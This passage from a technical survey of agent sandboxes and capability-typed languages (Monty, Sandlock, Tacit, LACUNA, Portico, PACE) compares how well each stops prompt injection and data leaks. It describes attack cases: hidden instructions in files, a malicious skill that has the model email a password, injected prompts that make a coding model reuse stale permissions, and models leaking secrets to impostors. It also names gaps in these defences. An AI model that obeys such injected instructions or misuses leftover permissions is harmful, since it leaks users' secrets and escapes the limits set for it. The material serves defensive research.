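By then Pydantic had made a more important change by moving Monty out of the host's own process and into a separate worker process. Prefect, which helped pay for the second prize, observed that under the old design an escape compromised the host. Each worker now starts without the host's environment variables, where programs often keep their keys, and the host treats every message from the worker as hostile. Pydantic (2026) now says that no Monty process can ever be fully safe from crashes caused by memory errors, which fits the record better than the earlier confidence did. Version 1.7.0, released on 24 November, is labelled "Production/Stable".

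A worker is still an ordinary process, without restrictions from the operating system. An attacker who took one over could presumably open any file the user's account can open, much as in the internal mode of n8n's task runners. Each worker also serves up to 1,000 guests in turn by default, so a captured one could spy on later guests. Pydantic advises replacing the worker after each use if the guests do not trust one another. A host can also run the workers on another machine, where an escape would not give access to the agent's own files.

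Speed is the main argument for this design over a container. Pydantic's *Monty* reports 1.2 milliseconds for starting a sandbox and running ten commands, compared with 900 for Docker, a common container system. The comparison somewhat favors Monty because its workers were already running, while Docker had to start from scratch and repeat the earlier commands at each step.

### Permitted calls with harmful results

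Pydantic guarantees that a guest can reach only what the host gives it, but warns that it cannot guarantee those things are safe. For example, if the host supplies a function that fetches any web address, the guest can send requests to any site on the internet.

Narrower functions can also do great harm. In late 2026 thieves stole several billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. In its analysis of the theft, Trail of Bits points out that a server with permission to request signatures can misuse a protected key without extracting it. Some of the signatures installed standing instructions in a wallet, which allowed further transfers, including of money that arrived later, without a new signature from Binance. Keeping credentials with the host, as Code Mode does, prevents an attacker from using them elsewhere or after the agent has stopped, but the attacker can still make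 harmful requests while the agent is running, and a single request may be enough to cause great harm.

A check on single calls can also miss what Jing and colleagues describe as workflows that are dangerous as a whole, although each call looks harmless. For example, a sales agent normally reads customer lists and sends emails. CaMeL catches a harmful combination of the two if the list's permitted readers are set correctly and the email function has the right policy. It does not check whether the content is true. If somebody changes a figure in the meeting note and the reader copies it into a message to Bob, the policy allows the message because Bob may read everything in it.

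Hosts often leave doubtful cases to the user. When a policy refuses a call, the agent can show the user the call and ask for approval. This helps if requests are rare and the user can see what is wrong. But a user who has approved forty correct emails may approve the next one without reading it, and Eve's address may look as plausible as Bob's. A strict policy makes this worse because it leads to more requests. A system that tracks origins could at least show which file the address came from and who last edited it, which is easier to judge than the address alone.

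Mediation also stops at the edge of the sandbox, so if a trusted program later treats the guest's output as code or a command, the output can do things the guest could not.

### Sandlock and the operating system

Many agents also run shell commands, install packages and start compiled programs, which an interpreter like Monty cannot do. All of these, and any guest that escapes from an interpreter, must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file or use the network. Restrictions in the kernel therefore apply whatever language the code is written in.

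*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that sets such restrictions for single commands on a developer's own Linux machine. The tool needs no administrator rights and has about 7,000 lines of code. It divides its rules into two groups according to when it can tell whether an action is allowed.

Sandlock sets some rules before a command starts, such as which directories it may read and which network ports it may use. The kernel enforces these rules on its own through two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the command and passes the decision to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox.

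Sandlock's supervisor has to handle values that change after it checks them but before they are used. In a program whose threads share memory, one thread can ask to connect to a permitted server, and another can overwrite the address after the check but before the kernel reads it. The supervisor therefore copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. The replacement that Maffeis and colleagues proposed for Facebook's `idx` used the same principle. Sandlock never puts file paths through such a check because the kernel's own rules cover them.

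The host can also tighten the rules while a command runs. Installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually does not, so the host can withdraw network access as soon as the tests start. Wang and Zheng's example also flags any command that contains `curl`, a common download tool. They stress that this flag is only a signal, because an attacker can rename the tool or write another one. Withdrawing network access blocks those tools too.

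Sandlock's most useful feature against prompt injection is its pipeline, which gives each stage of a task its own restrictions. Prompt injection is most dangerous when one process can read private data, takes in untrusted text and can send messages out. With Sandlock, a host can put the step that handles untrusted text in a stage without network access. CaMeL separates the work in the same way, but in Sandlock the kernel enforces the separation, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls the code in that stage. Running Monty's workers in such a stage would also limit what an escaped guest could do.

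Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and a Redis database ran at full speed inside it. Wang and Zheng took these measurements on one workstation and call their evaluation preliminary. They trust the kernel and do not consider kernel flaws, side channels or deliberate resource exhaustion. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and refuses to run on older kernels rather than silently enforcing less.

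The kernel handles files and connections but doesn't track where the data in a message came from. A command allowed to contact a company's server may also be able to reach an attacker's account on that server. Sandlock can restrict web requests by method, host and path, but it can read encrypted requests only if the sandboxed program accepts a special certificate. The stages of a pipeline also still pass data to one another, so if the first stage reads private files and writes a summary containing a password, the second stage can send that password to any server it is allowed to contact.

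## Tacit, LACUNA and checking an agent's program before it runs

CaMeL, Monty and Sandlock check an agent's actions while its program runs. If one of them refuses the program's fourth call, the first three have already happened. Another approach has the agent write in a language whose types record which capabilities a piece of code can use, and runs only programs that pass the type checker.

### A function that may read a secret but not send it

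An ordinary type describes what a function takes and what it returns. Here are two functions in the language Scala, where `log` is once more the host's log:

```
val measure = (s: String) => s.length
val copy    = (s: String) => { log.push(s); s.length }
```

Both functions take a string and return a number, so most languages give them the same type. But `copy` also writes the string to the log, where other people may read it. A host that receives one of them from a guest cannot tell from the type which one it has. Under the object-capability rule, a guest needs a reference to `log` before it can write `copy`, but once it has the reference, it can hide it inside any function it passes on.

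Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, gives the functions different types:

```
measure: String -> Int
copy:    String ->{log} Int
```

The braces contain the capture set, a list of the capabilities the function may use. The compiler infers it from the function's body and any functions the body calls. `measure` has an empty capture set, so it is a pure function.

A host can now let guest code compute with a secret that the code cannot pass on. It puts the secret in an object of this class:

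```
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`T` and `U` stand for any types. The guest has no method that returns the secret itself. It can only give `map` a function, which `map` applies to the secret, wrapping the result in a new `Classified` object:

```
secret.map(s => s.length)                    // accepted
secret.map(s => { log.push(s); s.length })   // rejected
```

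Both functions read the secret. The compiler rejects the second because `map` requires a pure function and this one uses `log`. It would also reject a function that printed the secret or sent it to a server, as long as printing and sending require tracked capabilities. The length of the secret stays wrapped too, because a guest that could read such results could reconstruct the secret from many of them.

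Capture sets can also confine a capability to one block of code:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/project") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("prices.txt").read()
}
```

The capability `fs` is valid only inside the braces. The guest tries to return a function that would read the file after the block ends. That function's type would have to include `fs`, a name that doesn't exist outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program.

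### Tacit's treatment of classified files

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Tacit, a system that Martin Odersky's group at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, published in March 2026. Odersky designed the Scala programming language. Tacit is an MCP server, so existing agents can connect to it without modification. The agent sends Scala code to the server. If the code compiles, the server runs it and returns the printed output. Otherwise, the server returns the compiler's error messages and the agent can try again.

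Full Scala has features that would defeat the checks. A type cast, for example, tells the compiler to accept a type it cannot confirm, so a guest could use one to pass off `copy` as a pure function. Tacit therefore compiles guest code in a subset of Scala, which Scala's *Safe Mode* describes as being for agent-generated and other untrusted code. The subset excludes unchecked casts and reflection, which looks up parts of a program by name at run time. Guest code may use global objects only if those objects obey the same rules or a programmer has vouched for them.

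The guest reaches files, other programs and the network through Tacit's library. The user marks certain folders as classified, and the library wraps whatever the guest reads from them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract. The agent might write:

```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/legal") {
  val text = readClassified("/legal/secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarize this contract.", text)
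}
println(summary)
```

The function `chat` sends the text to a second model, which runs locally and has no tools, and returns the answer wrapped. The last line prints the summary on the user's screen, but the agent receives only `Classified(****)`. The contract therefore never reaches the model that writes the programs, and neither does any instruction hidden in it.

Pure functions can still raise errors, and an error message could contain the secret. Tacit catches these errors when the program runs and hides their contents. This can confuse agents, because a failed function may look as if it succeeded and produced nothing. In one test, the researchers told the models to return a message such as "No matching transaction" instead of raising an error.

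CaMeL attaches records of origin to data, whereas Tacit tracks what code can do. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Tacit's agent reads the output of one program before it writes the next, so text from an unclassified file can mislead it. The compiler stops a misled agent from sending classified data anywhere, but the agent can still misuse any permission it has, for instance by overwriting the project's own files.

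Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of API keys, credentials and confidential documents. They combined 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. Each model also attempted all the tasks and requests with the same files unwrapped. The table gives percentages.

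| Model and measure | With classified types | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, secrets kept under injection | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, secrets kept from malicious users | 100 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks completed | 99.2 | 83.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, secrets kept under injection | 100 | 97.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5, secrets kept from malicious users | 100 | 27.3 |
| MiniMax M2.5, tasks completed | 90.0 | 88.3 |

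Without the types, MiniMax M2.5 leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2. The perfect scores in the first column are expected from the design, so they mainly show that the implementation had no obvious hole. More surprisingly, the restriction didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, even though many of them required work on the secret files, such as removing names from employee reviews. Claude's improvement may be due to the set-up, since without the types it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

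### LACUNA and programs that stop halfway

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, appeared in May. In Tacit, the agent sends programs to a separate server. In LACUNA, a program asks a model to write part of it during execution:

```
val total: Int = agent("Add up the unpaid invoices")
```

When the program reaches this line, the following happens:

1. LACUNA sends the model the request, the surrounding source code, the variables and functions available at that point, and the required type, here a whole number.
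2. The model writes Scala code.
3. The compiler checks the code as if a programmer had typed it in that place.
4. If the code passes, it runs and its result becomes `total`. If not, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a set number of times.

The code may contain further `agent` calls, which LACUNA handles the same way. A developer decides what the model's code can do by choosing which variables and functions are available at the call. If capture checking and safe mode are on, the code cannot use the network unless a network capability is available.

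Zhao and colleagues argue that checking the whole program first also prevents a common kind of accident. Suppose an agent writes two lines to move 50 dollars between accounts:

```
checking.withdraw(50)
savings.deposit("50")
```

The second line passes a string where the function needs a number. A Python interpreter would run the first line before raising an error on the second, so the money would leave one account without reaching the other. If the agent then corrected the mistake and ran the program again, it would withdraw another 50 dollars. LACUNA rejects both lines before either runs, so the agent can retry with the accounts unchanged.

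A program that passes the check can still stop halfway. The bank's server may fail between the two calls, or a run-time check may block the second. Nested `agent` calls bring back part of the original problem, because LACUNA requests their code only when execution reaches them. If a program withdraws money and then calls a model to write the deposit code, the compiler may reject every attempt, leaving the money withdrawn but not deposited.

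LACUNA also makes classified data more useful. In Tacit, the agent has to write the function for `map` without seeing the data. With LACUNA, that function can contain an `agent` call to a trusted local model, which sees the data and writes code to suit it. An instruction in the data may mislead the local model, but the compiler still requires its code to be pure.

### AgentDojo and the types of its tools

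Both research groups ported the AgentDojo tasks and attacks to their systems and ran two older models, for which Debenedetti and colleagues had already published CaMeL's results. Each model faced about 950 attacks. The first four rows show the percentage of tasks completed.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL | Tacit | LACUNA | o4-mini: CaMeL | Tacit | LACUNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank | 52.8 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 62.5 | 59.0 | 66.0 |
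| Office | 53.8 | 50.5 | 56.3 | 81.4 | 52.9 | 55.5 |
| Slack | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.9 | 68.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 64.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| Successful attacks | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Odersky and colleagues call Tacit's usefulness comparable to CaMeL's. That is fair for Gemini, except on the travel tasks, where CaMeL hardly worked. With o4-mini, Tacit completed 29 percentage points fewer of the office tasks than CaMeL and 21 points fewer of the Slack tasks. Tacit's one failure was the same scoring error over quoted hotel reviews that occurred in CaMeL's own evaluation. Zhao and colleagues connect LACUNA's eight failures with the method's inability to stop a misled model from misusing capabilities that the task legitimately needs.

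In the published list of Tacit's tools for this test, `sendMoney` and `sendEmail` have no capability in their types. The models are also warned that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. So a program could apparently read a classified bill and pay it from inside `map`, as many of the bank tasks require. If so, the compiler was not enforcing purity for these tools, and the protection came mostly from keeping the attacker's text away from the model that wrote the program. The second model still read that text, and could have returned the attacker's account number as the one to pay.

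### How agents cope with the compiler

Models are trained on far less Scala than Python, and on almost no Scala with capture checking. The following table shows the percentage of tasks solved by agents that wrote typed programs and by agents that called the same tools one at a time. τ²-bench simulates customer service conversations, and SWE-bench Lite contains 300 real software bugs.

| System and model | Test | Ordinary tool calls | Typed programs |
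| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit, gpt-oss-120b | τ²-bench, airline | 43.8 | 45.2 |
| | τ²-bench, retail | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| Tacit, MiniMax M2.5 | τ²-bench, airline | 58.4 | 61.0 |
| | τ²-bench, retail | 75.1 | 77.5 |
| | SWE-bench Lite | 43.3 | 41.7 |
| Tacit, DeepSeek V3.2 | τ²-bench, airline | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| | τ²-bench, retail | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | τ²-bench, four settings | 90.0 | 76.0 |
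| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | τ²-bench, four settings | 33.2 | 29.1 |

Tacit's small gains probably come from the clearer descriptions of what each tool returns. The customer service tools, like those for AgentDojo, have no capabilities in their types, so these tests show that models can write typed Scala but provide little evidence of how they handle capture sets. SWE-bench Lite tests this better because the agent had to request access to files and commands through Tacit's library. The agent solved slightly fewer tasks on that benchmark.

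Zhao and colleagues describe LACUNA's 76 percent as on par with the ordinary agent, but LACUNA failed more than twice as many tasks. Since Tacit did well on the same benchmark, the types alone probably don't explain the extra failures. LACUNA turns each customer message into a program that has to fit with everything the earlier programs defined, which leaves more room for mistakes. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA answered 27.1 percent of 830 difficult research questions, but the researchers ran no untyped agent for comparison.

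Most rejections come from coding mistakes that have little to do with security, such as not handling a missing value or writing one dollar sign in a string where Scala requires two. The compiler identifies the line, and the agent usually fixes the mistake at once. With Tacit, between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of the customer service programs needed a retry, and those needed 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average. Checking takes less than a second once the compiler has started.

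The compiler also caught the errors it was meant to catch. When one agent tried to print a GitHub key from inside `map`, the compiler reported that the function used a capability where `map` allowed none. Another agent tried to return a list of open files from a block whose permission was about to end.

Models that are weaker at programming do much worse. LACUNA's compiler rejected 22.4 percent of the programs DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote for the retail tasks, about seven rejections per task. It rejected only 3.2 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's programs on retail tasks but 89 percent on telecom tasks, where the agent made almost no progress. Rejecting the programs kept them from doing harm but left the customers without help.

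### When a permission should end

A type can tie a permission to a block of code, but the right moment to end the permission may depend on events outside the program. For example, a developer might want to let an agent edit a file until the tests pass. The compiler checks the program before the tests run, so it cannot determine when they will pass. In Tacit, the agent's next program can also request the same access again. ATC, a coding agent built on Tacit, adds temporary permissions and permissions for a single session, according to Glama's *TACIT*.

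*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with permissions that outlast their purpose. It presents Portico, a monitor that stands between a coding agent and its tools and follows a contract written for the task. In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it through to a second:

1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test.
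2. It asks to read the packaging notes, which look relevant. The contract forbids this, and Portico refuses.
3. It asks for the second file, which the contract allows on request. Portico issues handles for reading and writing it, which are references valid only for this one grant.
4. The agent edits the file, and Portico runs the tests.
5. When the tests pass, Portico cancels the handles and removes them from the list of tools that the model sees. If the agent tries an old handle again, Portico refuses.

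A permission ends only after an event that Portico can trust, such as a test it ran itself or a decision by the user. The agent's own report that it has finished does not end the permission.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a copy that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. Afterwards, the copy always let the agent read the file again, and Portico never did. In six other cases, a hidden instruction told the model Qwen3-Coder 30B to reuse an old permission to write a file, change version-control data or contact a server. All six attempts succeeded against the copy and none against Portico. This confirms that revocation works as intended, though the copy lacked the only feature that could have stopped these attempts.

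In 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, agents under Portico always stayed within the contract and succeeded in 87 percent. With a fixed allowlist, they succeeded in 97 percent but stayed within the contract in only 92 percent. When Portico granted no permissions after the start, agents succeeded in just 21 percent, so granting permissions on request is clearly worthwhile. But ending permissions too early can prevent agents from completing tasks. In tests on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42 tasks with revocation and all 42 without it.

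Revoking access to a file also leaves anything the agent has already read from it, such as a password, in the agent's context.

### Whether this data may be used for this call

Bob's address and Eve's address are both strings, so a program that emails a report to Bob has the same type as one that emails it to Eve. Types could distinguish strings by origin, but somebody would still have to decide which origins each call should accept, and that often depends on what the user asked for.

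Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *PACE* why reviewing code in advance may not settle such questions. Their example is a skill, a package of instructions and code that an agent can install. The code always calls `send_email(body)`, and the instructions tell the model in plain language how to write `body`. An honest skill uses a fixed template, while a malicious one with the same code instructs the model to include a password from its context.

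Li and colleagues prove that if a review gives both skills the same verdict, it must keep the check on outgoing email for both, because removing it would let the malicious one leak the password. The theorem doesn't apply to reviews that can tell the two apart. Tacit, for example, would prevent this leak if the password came from a classified file, because the password would never enter the model's context.

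PACE therefore decides immediately before each call, when the actual arguments are known. It first traces where the arguments came from by comparing them with values that earlier tools returned. If untrusted or protected data could influence an unsafe effect, PACE looks for the least disruptive way to break the connection. In practice it must either block the call or neutralise every argument that carries such data. PACE then compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorises, including its purpose, the resources involved, any budget and the expiry time.

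Li and colleagues switched the checks on separately in a study of 1,167 cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. AgentDyn is another benchmark of agents under attack. The results are percentages.

| Checks in use | AgentDojo: tasks completed | Attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8 | 37.4 | 66.7 | 25.0 |
| Origin only | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
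| Authority only | 64.6 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
| Full system | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

Blocking every unsafe call that untrusted data might have influenced stops the attacks but also stops most of the agent's work, since nearly everything an agent does follows from something it has read. The full system recovers many of the blocked tasks by letting the second check overrule the origin check. In the version Li and colleagues proved safe, a call that the origin check blocks stays blocked, so the version they tested is weaker.

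On eight complete benchmarks with three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It reduced agents' usefulness by at most three percentage points, so the halving on AgentDyn in the table may reflect the choice of cases. Its worst result in the main comparison was on the InjecAgent benchmark, where 30.8 percent of attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6-luna, down from 50.5 percent. Li and colleagues also let an automated attacker adapt to each refusal in 30 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 21 cases against an unprotected agent and in none against PACE, though zero successes in 30 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

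PACE traces data by comparison, so it recognises a secret in several common encodings but not after the model has paraphrased it, translated it or split it up. A refusal can also reveal something about the data that caused it. Tacit's compiler avoids this leak because it accepts or rejects a program based only on the source code.

### The compiler, the library, the tools and the policy

Odersky and colleagues chose Scala because they know of no other production-ready language that tracks capabilities in its types. The Scala documentation, though, describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". The core of the type system has machine-checked proofs, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides the guarantees Tacit needs. Even a correct compiler would not protect the host from a memory bug in the software that runs the compiled program, so Odersky and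 colleagues also recommend a sandbox.

Tacit's reusable library has about 1,000 lines of Scala. Some library code must use features that safe mode forbids, such as a hidden variable that stores earlier results for speed. The programmer marks this code as safe, and the compiler does not verify the claim. The library also enforces many limits at run time. For example, a guest's program names the directory to open, and the library must refuse any directory that the user has not allowed.

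External commands are a larger gap, because their effects don't appear in any Scala type. Tacit runs only commands on an allowlist, and its strict mode also refuses file commands such as `cat`. This last rule is a blacklist and, like most blacklists, is incomplete. If the allowlist includes Python, a Python script can read the same files.

The compiler's check also depends on the tools' declared types being accurate. `chat` counts as pure although it sends text to another model, which is justified only if that model keeps nothing for later requests. PACE and Portico rely on similar descriptions of what each tool does. PACE refuses to call a tool that has no description, but it cannot detect when a tool does something its description leaves out.

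Finally, somebody has to write the policy. Tacit treats a password outside the classified folders as an ordinary string, and LACUNA doesn't protect anything that the developer has made available unnecessarily. Santos-Grueiro deliberately put mistakes into one of Portico's contracts. The agent could not finish when the contract allowed too little, which a user would notice, but when the contract allowed the wrong file, Portico granted access to it.
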